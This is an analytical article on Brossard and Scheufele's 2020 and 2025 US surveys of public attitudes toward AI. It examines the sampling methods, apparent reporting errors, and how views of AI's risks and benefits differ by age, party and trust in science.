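# Dominique Brossard's national surveys of American attitudes toward artificial intelligence

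## Who made the surveys and how they were done

Dominique Brossard and Dietram Scheufele, science communication researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, study how people outside science form opinions about new technologies. With a changing group of colleagues, they have twice surveyed a national sample of American adults about artificial intelligence, in early 2020 and in October 2025. Between the two surveys, they published several papers on who holds which opinions and why.

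AI is a relatively recent subject for Brossard and Scheufele. Brossard co-runs the Science Communication Incubator Lab, which the university shares with the Morgridge Institute for Research in Madison. The institute's 2026 profile, *SCI Lab*, lists AI alongside other disputed technologies, including stem cells, cloning, gene editing and genetically modified food. Scheufele has worked for almost three decades on framing, the study of how the way information is presented changes people's response to it. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), he rejected the "deficit model", the idea that people distrust science because they know too little about it. Consistent with that view, the questionnaires cover trust, party and news habits as well as knowledge.

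Scheufele, Brossard and their colleague Todd Newman explained why they turned to AI as a subject in a 2023 essay, *Experts Alone Can't Handle AI*, which Civil Beat republished. They argued that AI raises hard choices faster than democracies can work through them. They wrote that technical experts can explain what AI might do, but only a wider debate about values can settle which uses are acceptable.

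Calice, Bao and colleagues reported the first national survey, conducted in 2020, in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (2020), a topline report that lists each question with the percentage choosing each answer and adds little analysis. *Polarized platforms* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2023), online since 2021, examined how partisanship shapes the belief that social media algorithms skew the news. *Whose AI* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) sorted the 2020 survey's 2,700 respondents into groups with similar views of AI's risks and benefits. Luye Bao surveyed AI researchers at American institutions in spring 2022 for a doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *In AI We Trust* (2023) examined trust in those who manage AI, and *Societal guardrails for AI* (Eom, Newman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed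 what researchers know about public opinion on AI. The second national survey was conducted in 2025, and Eom, Mackey and colleagues reported it in June 2026 under the same title as the first.

### The two designs

| | 2020 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Panel company | YouGov | Bovitz-Forthright |
| Fieldwork | February to March 2020 | 7 to 16 October 2025 |
| Respondents | 2,700 | 2,519 |
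| Completion rate | 41.3% | not given |
| Matching or weighting | matched on gender, age, race and education | none described |
| Funders | Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, through the university | the same, plus the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute |

No AI company appears among the funders. Scheufele's consulting clients include Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, according to the European Science-Media Hub's biography *Dietram A. Scheufele*, which does not connect that work with the surveys.

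The 2025 AI survey ran in parallel with two other Forthright surveys, one on human gene editing and one on brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow from human cells. *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) pools all three. The combined sample is 7,066 people, a figure that is useful for checking the AI survey's tables.

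### What "representative" means for an opt-in panel

Both surveys drew on opt-in panels, pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. The older method picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as all residential addresses. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) notes that such samples were the gold standard of polling for decades, and that opt-in samples became more common as random ones grew expensive. An online survey can also use a random sample if the company recruits its panel by mail from randomly chosen addresses.

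When a survey uses a random sample, "nationally representative" mainly describes how people were selected. Every adult on the list had a known chance of selection, so researchers can use probability theory to estimate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. Refusals weaken that claim, which is partly why pollsters weight their data. When a survey uses an opt-in panel, the phrase can only mean that the sample matches the country on certain traits. Generalizing the panel's opinions to the country requires assuming that people who join survey panels hold much the same opinions as people of the same age, sex, race and education who don't. That is a significant assumption for a survey about technology, since everyone on an online panel is comfortable enough with computers to have joined one.

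YouGov uses a method called sample matching to make its samples resemble the population. Calice and colleagues describe it in one sentence, but GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, published the details for a comparable YouGov survey from 2018. YouGov first drew a target sample from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. It interviewed 2,387 panel members and kept the 2,000 who best matched the target on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the responses so that groups still underrepresented in the sample counted for more. Calice and colleagues mention the matching but not the weighting. Their completion rate of 41.3% is of little use for judging representativeness, because it leaves out everyone who never joined the panel.

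### Did the group weight the 2025 results?

Of the 2025 respondents, 44.1% were Democrats, 28.5% Republicans and 18.5% independents; the remaining 8.9% had no party label. A partisan imbalance in the sample matters little if weighting corrects it. Eom and colleagues don't mention weights, but their tables can be used to test whether the results were weighted.

The reported total for support of federal funding of AI research, 46.5%, does not match what an unweighted survey would produce. Support was 35.2% among people with a high school education or less, 45.6% among those with some college and 54.5% among graduates. In an unweighted survey, the total would be the average of these figures in proportion to the printed subgroup sizes, which is 45.7%.

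The printed group sizes look wrong, though. They put graduates at 42.4% of the sample and people with high school or less at 35.4%, while Mackey and colleagues report 36.1% and 21.7% for the three pooled surveys. If the education labels in the AI table are misplaced and its three groups follow the pooled pattern, the average becomes 46.5%, exactly the reported total. The same correction also gives the reported total for industry funding, 52.0%. The results are therefore very probably unweighted, at least by education.

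The sample's makeup shifts the totals a little. On the corrected labels, only about 22% of the sample stopped at high school, compared with more than a third of American adults, and support for AI research funding rises with education. The surplus of Democrats has only a small effect. Making the two parties equal in size would mean moving 7.8% of the sample from Democrat to Republican, which would shift any total by 7.8% of the gap between the parties. On federal funding, where the parties are almost ten points apart, the total would drop by less than one point. A thirty-point gap would shift a total by a little over two points.

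Among respondents with a party label, Republicans are 31% of the AI sample but about 42% of the two sibling samples combined. Samples of this size could not plausibly differ that much by chance. Either the three samples differed in make-up, although they came from one panel within weeks of each other, or one of the tables contains another error.

### Sampling error, and what it leaves out

The margin of error is the range within which random sampling alone would usually place the true figure, "usually" meaning nineteen times in twenty. For a proportion *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people it is

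1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly (*p* = 0.5), so pollsters generally quote the margin for that case. In 2025 it was about 2 percentage points for all 2,519 respondents and 5.6 points for the 305 aged 18 to 25. If 57% of those young adults gave some answer, the figure for all Americans that age could be between about 51% and 63%.

Comparisons between groups are even less certain, because both figures have a margin of error. The margin for the 410 respondents aged 26 to 35 is 4.8 points. The margin for the difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so the two youngest groups have to differ by more than about 7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

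These margins of error are called "nominal" because they come from a formula for random samples, and this sample was not drawn at random. Pollsters disagree about whether to publish such margins. In its 2010 report on online panels, AAPOR treated the practice as misleading and advised against calling opt-in samples representative. The pollster Gary Langer brought up both judgements again at the association's conference in May 2026 (Langer, 2026). AAPOR's later guidance (AAPOR, 2016) is more permissive and includes the simple formula among four common ways of estimating the precision of such samples.

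The true uncertainty may well be larger than the formula suggests, partly because weighting reduces precision, even in random samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a margin of 3.48 points for 1,320 members of a random-sample panel, where the formula alone would give 2.7. The group's 2025 results are apparently unweighted, which avoids this loss of precision but leaves the make-up of the sample uncorrected.

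Self-selection is the bigger worry because a larger sample does not reduce it. If panel members are keener on technology than the general public, a survey of ten thousand of them will be as skewed as a survey of two thousand, although its nominal margin of error will be smaller. Weighting can help, but OPRE (2024), a US government research office, points out that it relies on estimates of each person's "unknown (and unknowable)" chance of taking part.

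Some respondents are also not who they say they are. In a 2022 talk to the Washington Statistical Society, Courtney Kennedy reported that bogus interviews in opt-in samples cluster in certain subgroups, so a sizeable share of the people counted in a subgroup may not belong to it. This is a reason to treat results for small groups, such as the 305 young adults, with more caution than their 5.6-point margin of error alone would justify.

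*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* (2026) compared nine samples, including one from Forthright and totaling 13,053 respondents, with a major academic election survey. Forthright, which fills demographic quotas, was among the more representative in both demographics and attitudes. However, its respondents were less attentive and careful, largely because so many answered on their phones. Two simple attention checks at the start removed much of that problem, but Eom and colleagues do not mention using any.

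### Comparing 2020 with 2025

By the formula, a change between the two surveys must exceed about 2.7 points to be distinguished from sampling error. But several things besides public opinion also changed, including the panel company. YouGov and Forthright recruit different people and balance their samples differently. No one gave both panels the same questions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of any change comes from switching companies.

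The description of AI that respondents read before answering also grew. In 2020 it was two sentences long and said that AI means computers performing tasks that normally take human intelligence, and that it can do so without explicit human instructions. The 2025 version adds that AI can "learn", that it can work unsupervised and that it "can replace humans for many tasks". It also gives examples, including self-driving cars, face recognition in photo applications, music and film recommendations, medical research, the military and law enforcement. Scheufele's own work on framing gives reason to expect that such additions affect the answers. The direction is hard to guess, since a reader might be alarmed by the line about replacing humans and reassured by the mention of medical research. Chatbots are not among the examples, although by October 2025 many respondents surely had them in mind.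 Generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, had a separate description and separate questions.

The questions on risk and benefit changed too. In 2020 respondents rated AI's effect on "democratic society", on "most Americans" and on "you personally". In 2025 the first became "society" and the second "the average American". Dropping "democratic" matters because someone worried about fake election videos but hopeful about new medicines could reasonably rate the two versions differently. Only "you personally" appeared in both years, so that question offers the cleanest comparison, although the panel and description also changed.

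Party results are also hard to compare between the 2020 and 2025 reports. The 2020 report separates leaners, people who do not identify with a party but say they lean toward one, from both partisans and independents. The 2025 report has only three groups. Its small share of independents is consistent with counting leaners as members of the party they lean toward, but Eom and colleagues do not explain how they assigned people to groups.

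Eom and colleagues call the earlier document their "2022 topline report" because its cover says "Updated April 2022", but the update involved no new interviews. The two surveys were more than five and a half years apart, not about three years as the label implies.

Two surveys cannot show when opinion moved in the gap between them. A long series from the Pew Research Center (2026) gives an idea of what is missing. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned, though the first round used different wording. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every round since, up to June 2026.

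## How Americans rated AI's risks and benefits in 2020 and 2025

In both surveys, respondents rated how risky, and then how beneficial, AI would be for society, the typical American and themselves. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two of five answers, followed by the share who chose the middle answer, "somewhat", or higher.

| | Top two answers, 2020 | Top two answers, 2025 | At least "somewhat", 2020 | At least "somewhat", 2025 |
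|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to society | 32.8% | 48.6% | 76.1% | 85.6% |
| Risk to the typical American | 29.4% | 34.7% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Risk to oneself | 22.9% | 24.1% | 62.2% | 58.5% |
| Benefit to society | 18.7% | 25.5% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Benefit to the typical American | 19.7% | 22.7% | 68.3% | 73.4% |
| Benefit to oneself | 17.9% | 25.3% | 59.4% | 68.5% |

The sixteen-point rise in the share of Americans who saw a high risk to society may be partly due to a change in wording, since the 2020 question was about "democratic society". Perceived benefit to society also rose, so more Americans now expect AI to have large effects, both good and bad.

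The results were milder for the questions about "you personally", whose wording stayed the same. The share of people who saw a high risk to themselves hardly changed, while the share who saw a high benefit rose by more than seven points. When "somewhat" answers are included, the share who saw a personal risk fell, and by 2025 it was ten points below the share who saw a benefit. The change of panel company could explain part of this if Forthright's members are keener on technology than YouGov's.

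The share of respondents who saw AI as beneficial rose between 2020 and 2025, whether or not "somewhat" answers are counted. Anyone comparing the two years' summaries would think it had collapsed, because the summaries use different counts. In their 2020 summary, Calice and colleagues included the "somewhat" answers and reported that a majority, 65.0%, saw AI as beneficial for democratic society. In their 2025 summary, Eom and colleagues left those answers out and reported that only about a quarter saw it as beneficial for society.

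It is also unclear how the top two answers were worded in 2025. The main table labels them "mostly" and "very", as in 2020, but the text and the breakdowns usually use "very" and "extremely". If respondents saw the stronger labels, the top two answers required a stronger opinion in 2025 than in 2020, and the table understates the rise in both perceived risk and perceived benefit.

### How a middle answer changes the apparent mood

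About half of the 2025 respondents called AI "somewhat beneficial" for society. Some may have been mildly enthusiastic, and others may have had no opinion and picked the middle of the scale. Surveys that ask people to weigh good against bad have a similar problem. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published online by Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the size of the lead depended heavily on whether respondents could choose a middle answer.

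The five surveys include the Annenberg survey and a Pew survey that McClain and Park (2026) also analyzed in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The other three are Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the poll behind ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

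| Survey, 2026 | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, June | Concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July | Impact on the US | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | none reported | 34% |
| ABC News, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | none reported | 42% |

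Only 9% of Gallup's respondents said AI does more good than harm, yet 42% in the ABC News poll called it good for society. Opinion surely did not change that much between May and October. The two questions are only roughly equivalent, but comparing them suggests that removing the middle answer adds 18 points to the negative side and 33 to the positive side. Many people in the middle seem to favor AI when they have to choose. Negative views outnumber positive ones by more than four to one in the Gallup survey and by less than three to two in the ABC News poll.

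The 2025 survey's results on society fit Roser's conclusion, since almost twice as many people saw high risk as high benefit. But the answers to one pair of questions don't fit it: Eom and colleagues found that 45.4% expected the use of AI "in science and technology" to improve the average person's life, while 34.9% expected it to make it worse.

The phrase "in science and technology" may have made people think of medicine. Of thirteen areas in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one (57% against 16%). The opt-in panel could also have biased the answers, and Roser left out opt-in polls for that reason. Timing may matter too, because opinion has worsened on some measures since October 2025. In Gallup's series, the share seeing more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. In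 Quinnipiac University's, it rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Pew's measure of concern barely changed.

### Why AI seems riskier for society than for oneself

In 2025, respondents were twice as likely to see high risk for society as for themselves. The gap was 24.5 points, up from about ten in 2020. Other surveys show the same pattern. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that 40% of Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, while 31% expect a negative effect on themselves. The gap is especially wide on jobs. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of adults said AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were worried about their own job.

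Such answers can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, that would be a serious problem for society but a modest risk for each worker. False information in an election campaign can likewise damage a democracy without doing much harm to any one voter.

The share of respondents who perceived high risk was 13.9 points lower for "the average American" than for "society". Optimism about oneself can't explain that gap, because neither question is about the respondent. The share was another 10.6 points lower for "you personally". Optimism is a more plausible explanation for this second gap, since most people can't be much safer than average. Members of an online panel may also have some grounds for thinking they are better placed than other people.

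### Support for research and funding

Support for AI research rose from 53.3% in 2020 to 61.2% in 2025. Opposition also rose, from 17.1% to about 19.5%, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell by ten points. The wording of the statement broadened from research "on AI" in 2020 to research that "involves" AI in 2025, which could include a cancer study that uses AI to read scans.

People were less sure about funding AI research. In 2025, 46.5% supported federal funding and 32.2% opposed it, while about 52% supported industry funding and 24.2% opposed it. More people opposed federal funding than opposed the research itself, so at least one respondent in eight opposed the funding but not the research.

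The 2026 report mistakenly repeats its federal-funding results in the breakdowns of "research" support by party, age, gender, education and income. Those breakdowns show a total of 46.5%, the federal-funding figure, instead of the correct 61.2%.

The summary gives graduates' support as 54.5% for research and 68.7% for federal funding, but the two labels are probably swapped. The tables give 54.5% for federal funding, and 68.7% appears in none of them. The summary's figures for men don't match the tables either. This section uses the tables' figures because they are more consistent with one another.

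### Jobs, unintended harms and moral objections

In the 2020 survey, well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, 65.4% of Americans thought it likely, very likely or certain that AI would displace workers by automating their jobs, and 64.6% thought the same about AI giving some people too much power. Fewer than 37% said the same of any benefit on the list. When "somewhat likely" answers are included, 73% expected AI to help fight terrorism.

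The 2025 report has no matching question on jobs, but other surveys show that more Americans have come to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park reported that 71% of Americans expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% expected fewer jobs within ten years. These figures don't show a trend since 2020, because the 2020 result was about displaced workers, and AI could displace many workers without reducing the total number of jobs if they find other work.

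The 2020 and 2025 surveys asked different questions about side effects, so the results are not directly comparable. In 2020, 69.0% of respondents agreed that AI would have "unintended consequences". In 2025, 69.5% agreed that it would have harmful unintended consequences, and 51.7% said in a separate question that they expected valuable ones. The two 2025 figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents expected both.

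In 2025, many Americans had moral concerns about AI, but fewer rejected it altogether. Eom and colleagues found that 59.4% thought AI would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, while 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits and 49.5% disagreed. At least 32.9% of the sample, then, expected AI to cross such boundaries but did not agree that creating it is wrong. They may object to particular uses of AI, or they may have found it easier to agree with a statement than to dispute it, a common problem with questions of this type.

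Eom and colleagues describe the moral answers as showing a slight preference for pursuing AI's benefits, but the evidence is mixed. While 35.6% agreed it would be irresponsible not to create AI, 33.8% disagreed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On another question, which their summary leaves out, 43.8% disagreed that humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI, and only 26.7% agreed. Most respondents seem to think creating AI is permissible, but that doesn't mean they consider it a duty.

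### Generative AI

Respondents saw generative AI as both less risky and less beneficial than AI in general. For society, 40.3% saw high risk and 21.7% saw high benefit. For themselves, about 23% saw high risk and about 21% saw high benefit. The descriptions they read may account for some of the difference between generative AI and AI in general. The description of AI in general mentioned military uses and machines replacing humans, while the one of generative AI called it a tool for producing "unique and original creations".

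Nearly half of respondents (48.8%) agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, but far fewer thought it could tell true from false (25.6%) or right from wrong (20.2%). Even so, 65.3% agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Some respondents may have been thinking of the companies that build the systems, since it is odd to hold something responsible if it can't tell right from wrong.

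### What people knew about AI

In 2020, Calice and colleagues gave respondents nine true-or-false statements about AI, with "don't know" as an option. Respondents got about four right on average, while 24.3% got six or more right and 13.4% got none right. The easiest statement was that police use of AI can lead to systematic targeting of particular neighborhoods, which 63.3% correctly called true. The hardest was that AI research began in the early 2000s, which 27.6% correctly called false.

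Scores were low partly because people chose "don't know" about 31% of the time. When they did give an answer, they were right about 62% of the time.

People with high knowledge scores were more likely than those with low scores to see a high risk to democratic society (36.0% against 29.7%). They were also more likely to see a high benefit (19.6% against 14.4%). This is further evidence against the deficit model, at least as an explanation of worry about AI.

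The 2025 survey replaced the quiz with questions about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that generative AI sometimes produces. More people had seen AI give a convincing wrong answer (53.3%) than had heard that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up (46.6%). Most agreed that even a definitive answer may be wrong (74.4%) and rejected the idea that an internet connection stops AI from making things up (67.6%). Fewer (50.9%) rejected the claim that a well-written prompt always gets the truth.

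These results don't show whether people know more about AI than they did in 2020, because the questions were so different. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a more recent test of knowledge, from an opt-in survey in July and August 2026. Respondents judged 12 statements about AI and got 48% right on average. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

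### Education, income and gender

Education made almost no difference to perceived risk in either year. In 2025, 48.3% of people with a high school education or less and 48.1% of graduates perceived a high risk to society. The gap was wider for perceived benefit (20.8% against 27.8%) and much wider for support for industry funding (39.3% against 60.7%).

In 2020, graduates were both more supportive of AI and more wary of it than people with a high school education or less. In the report's tables, 58.0% of graduates supported the use of AI and 81.9% expected unintended consequences, compared with 34.7% and 57.4% of the less educated group. The report's text swaps the two figures for graduates, which makes it look as if more than four in five supported AI. Part of the gap between the groups comes from people with less education choosing "neither agree nor disagree" more often.

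Support rises with income too. In 2025, 41.4% of people in households earning under $35,000 supported federal funding, compared with 58.8% in those earning $200,000 or more. Support for industry funding was 46.2% and 68.2%, respectively. This may be because wealthier people expect to benefit more from AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 34% of upper-income Americans expected a positive effect on their own lives, twice the share among lower-income Americans.

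Women were more skeptical than men, and the gap was again larger on funding than on risk. In 2025, 51.0% of women and 45.1% of men saw high risk to society, while 40.0% of women and 53.7% of men supported federal funding. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, about twice as many women expected AI to affect them negatively as positively, while men were almost evenly split. The 2020 report has no breakdown by gender, so it is unclear whether the gap has grown.

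### The change among young adults

Age is where the two surveys differ most. The table shows the share of each age group choosing the top two answers about society.

| Age | High risk, 2020 | High risk, 2025 | High benefit, 2020 | High benefit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 30.9% | 57.4% | 25.3% | 23.6% |
| 26–35 | 25.4% | 52.7% | 22.7% | 30.5% |
| 36–64 | 36.0% | 47.3% | 17.3% | 26.9% |
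| 65 and over | 32.9% | 44.1% | 15.4% | 20.0% |

Between 2020 and 2025, the share of people who saw high risk in AI rose by about 27 points in both groups under 36 and by about 11 in both older groups. The youngest adults were the most likely to see high benefit in 2020, but by 2025 they were the only group in which that share had not risen. Their support for federal funding was 37.0%, about ten points below every other group. The 2025 difference in perceived risk between the two youngest groups could be due to chance, but the difference between the youngest and oldest groups is too large for that.

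Opt-in panels can give badly wrong results for young adults. Roser cites a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%.

Random samples do confirm that young adults have become more negative about AI. McClain and Park found that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. The share was 39% in 2024, so most of the rise came after that. Most of the adults under 30 in 2026 were already in that age group in 2024, so many of them must have changed their minds.

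Whether young people are now the most negative about AI depends on the question. People aged 65 and over were still slightly more likely than young people to be more concerned than excited, at 59%. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society, 48% of under-30s expected it to be negative, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. Older people were much more likely to say they weren't sure. Excluding unsure respondents from both groups narrows the gap from 13 points to about 8, so uncertainty explains only part of the difference.

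Among under-30s, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of people 65 and over, so unfamiliarity is not a good explanation for young people's views. Worry about work is probably only part of what has turned young adults against AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 surveys, 69% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative impact on employment, compared with 50% of the oldest group. But only 29% of under-30s were worried about losing their own job or hours, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. The age gap was wider on the environment, where 67% of under-30s and 35% of the oldest group expected a negative impact.

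## Trust, party and groups of opinion

Few people can judge for themselves how an AI system works, so their opinion of it may depend partly on whether they trust those who build and oversee it. In 2020, Calice and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted each of twelve groups to keep society's best interest in mind as AI developed. Only 23.2% chose one of the top two answers, "mostly trust" or "trust very much", for university scientists, the highest share for any group. The share was 19.1% for law enforcement agencies such as the FBI, 17.8% for industry scientists, 17.6% for the courts, between 14% and 15% each for Amazon, Apple and Google, 9.5% for Facebook and 8.5% for Congress. If "somewhat trust" is included, university scientists rise to 62.3% and Facebook (29.5%) replaces Congress (34.6%) in last place.

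Respondents seem to have rated groups such as Facebook and the FBI as a whole, so these ratings may have had little to do with AI. The survey also asked how much people trusted the same twelve groups with a rather different task, protecting their data privacy. For every group, the share of trusting answers was within two percentage points of its share on AI.

People who did well on the 2020 quiz about AI were more likely than those who did badly to trust university scientists (29.1% against 18.0%), but also to distrust Facebook (79.7% against 67.7%). Young adults were more trusting than older people: 31.0% of those aged 18 to 25 trusted university scientists, compared with 14.0% of those 65 and over. Young adults have since turned against AI, so this may no longer be true.

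The 2020 list omitted OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and predated Anthropic, which makes Claude. The closest question in the 2025 survey was about generative AI systems rather than companies. Eom and colleagues found that 28.9% of respondents thought such systems are designed to operate in the public's best interest, while 41.6% disagreed. 24.5% thought the systems are transparent about how they produce content. People who doubt the design of these systems presumably also doubt the companies that make them, but the 2025 report has no figures on that.

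### Is AI a nonpartisan issue?

Calice and colleagues called AI "a relatively non-partisan issue" in 2020, except on trust, and Eom and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about 2025. In the 2020 results by party below, the rows on trust and benefit include "somewhat" answers, while the row on risk counts only the top two answers.

| 2020 | Democrats | Lean Democratic | Independents | Lean Republican | Republicans |
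|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust university scientists on AI | 79.4% | 82.3% | 50.2% | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Trust the White House on AI | 27.4% | 17.2% | 31.4% | 62.8% | 68.4% |
| High risk to democratic society | 28.1% | 37.9% | 35.6% | 43.1% | 33.3% |
| Benefit to democratic society | 71.3% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| Support the use of AI | 55.1% | 52.7% | 33.9% | 39.7% | 40.4% |

The split over the White House almost certainly reflects who was president. Donald Trump held office during both the 2020 fieldwork and October 2025, so repeating the question in 2025 would not have shown whether the pattern reverses under a Democrat. The split over university scientists does not depend on an election in the same way. Eom and colleagues write that the parties still differ in their trust in scientists, but they give no figures.

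Views of AI's risks look nonpartisan only if the "somewhat" answers are counted. When Calice and colleagues included them, 75.0% of Democrats and 76.3% of Republicans saw a risk to democratic society. The share who saw a high risk was about five points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, with a similar gap between Republican and Democratic leaners. In each party, it was almost ten points higher among leaners than among committed partisans. Leaners were also more likely to expect unintended consequences and to distrust Facebook. In 2020, then, worries about AI were more closely related to how firmly people supported a party than to which party they chose.

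The parties were further apart on support. Support for the use of AI was about fifteen points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, which is hard to reconcile with the "non-partisan" label. Independents had the lowest support, mainly because 41.9% of them neither agreed nor disagreed. They were slightly less likely than Republicans to be opposed.

By 2025, most of the party differences in expectations had disappeared.

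| 2025 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk to society | 48.7% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| Benefit to society, including "somewhat" | 75.5% | 74.1% | 75.6% |
| High benefit to society | 27.1% | 20.0% | 29.0% |
| Support federal funding of AI research | 54.3% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| Support industry funding of AI research | 56.7% | 47.1% | 52.7% |

In the 2025 report's table, 75.6% of Republicans saw a benefit. The text gives 84.2%, but that is the Republican figure for risk, probably copied by mistake. In 2020, Democrats were ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to see a benefit, a gap that had closed by the 2025 report. The way the surveys grouped people who lean toward a party can't explain the change, because in 2020 these leaners gave almost the same answers on benefit as the party they leaned toward. The new panel and the change in wording from "democratic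 society" to "society" could explain some of it.

In 2025, the remaining disagreement between the parties was about public money. They were almost ten points apart on federal funding but only four points apart on industry funding. Republicans may simply be more reluctant to have the government pay for things.

Polls taken between the two surveys found Republicans more negative about AI than Democrats. Axios' *U.S. public opinion is evenly split on AI* (2023) cites an Ipsos poll from April 2023 in which 50% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats had a negative view of it. In a BlueLabs poll that June, a third of Republicans and a fifth of Democrats thought AI was harming daily life. The pollsters and the Wisconsin group asked different questions, so it isn't clear how much opinion changed between 2023 and 2025.

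Two people can give AI the same risk rating for different reasons. Bao cites a study of American news coverage of facial recognition in the first half of 2020. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about abuses by foreign governments, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about ethical problems such as the misuse of personal data. Readers of both kinds of outlet might call AI "very risky", and a single question about risk would count them as agreeing.

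More specific questions may bring out partisan disagreement. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on who would gain and lose from AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that these beliefs lined up with party preferences. The beliefs also predicted which policies people wanted. Those who saw AI as a threat favored measures to slow or stop job losses, while optimists favored helping workers adapt, for instance through retraining. Dolan gives no figures for the size of the party differences, so the report is better evidence that AI could become a partisan issue than that it already is one.

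### Trust in science and hope for AI

In 2025, trust in science divided respondents much more than party did. Eom and colleagues sorted them into low, moderate and high groups by what they call the cultural authority of science, a measure of how much a person trusts science as a source of knowledge and social guidance. In the high group, 36.6% saw high benefit to society from AI, compared with 18.0% in the low group. Support for federal funding of AI research was 62.2% in the high group and 32.0% in the low group, a gap three times as wide as the one between the parties.

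Perceived risk varied much less. Among people with low confidence in science, 52.9% saw high risk, compared with 44.4% of those with moderate confidence and 48.4% of those with high confidence. Confidence in science seems to go with greater hope for AI but not with much less fear of it. The pattern was similar for education.

The link with benefit exists partly because the measure includes confidence that science and technology are good for society. Someone who believes that about technology in general is likely to believe it about AI. The measure also combines attitudes that don't always go together. In 2020, 55.1% of respondents agreed that science is society's best way of producing reliable knowledge, but 22.3% agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public.

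### How latent class analysis finds groups

An average rating near the middle of a scale could come from a population with mostly moderate views or from two groups with opposing views. Breaking the results down by party or age helps reveal such groups only if they differ in party or age. Researchers can look for the groups directly with latent class analysis, which sorts people by their pattern of answers across several questions.

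The method assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own typical answers, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. The probability that a randomly chosen person gives a particular set of answers *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on is then

P(*y*) = Σₖ πₖ × P(*y*₁ | *k*) × P(*y*₂ | *k*) × …

Here πₖ is the share of the population in group *k*, and P(*y*₁ | *k*) is the probability that a member of that group gives answer *y*₁ to the first question. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the answers are unrelated within a group. For example, people who expect AI to threaten liberties also tend to expect it to worsen inequality, and the method assumes that group membership fully explains that connection.

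Suppose a hopeful group and a gloomy group are the same size. In both, 80% of members expect AI to eliminate jobs, but 70% of the hopeful group and only 20% of the gloomy group expect it to improve health. For someone who expects both, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the hopeful group and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the gloomy group. The probability that this person is in the hopeful group is therefore 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.08), or 78%. The answer about jobs doesn't affect this probability because both groups give it equally often.

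The computer has to find both the groups and their members. It starts with random guesses about the groups' sizes and typical answers, and calculates each respondent's probability of belonging to each group. It uses those probabilities to revise the guesses, then repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. A bad starting guess can lead to a bad solution, so researchers run the procedure many times with different starting guesses.

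They must also decide how many groups to look for. More groups always fit the data at least as well, so researchers use a score that penalizes complexity, often the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2ℓ + *p* ln(*n*)

In this formula, ℓ measures how well the model fits, *p* is the number of quantities it has to estimate and *n* is the number of respondents. Lower scores are better, but the score does not always show how many groups to use. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used data from Pew and found that the score was still falling at seven groups, the most they tried. They chose four because the improvements became smaller after that, and because one group in the five-group version had only 1.5% of the sample. Researchers also have to use their judgment when they name the groups.

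### Five groups, or four

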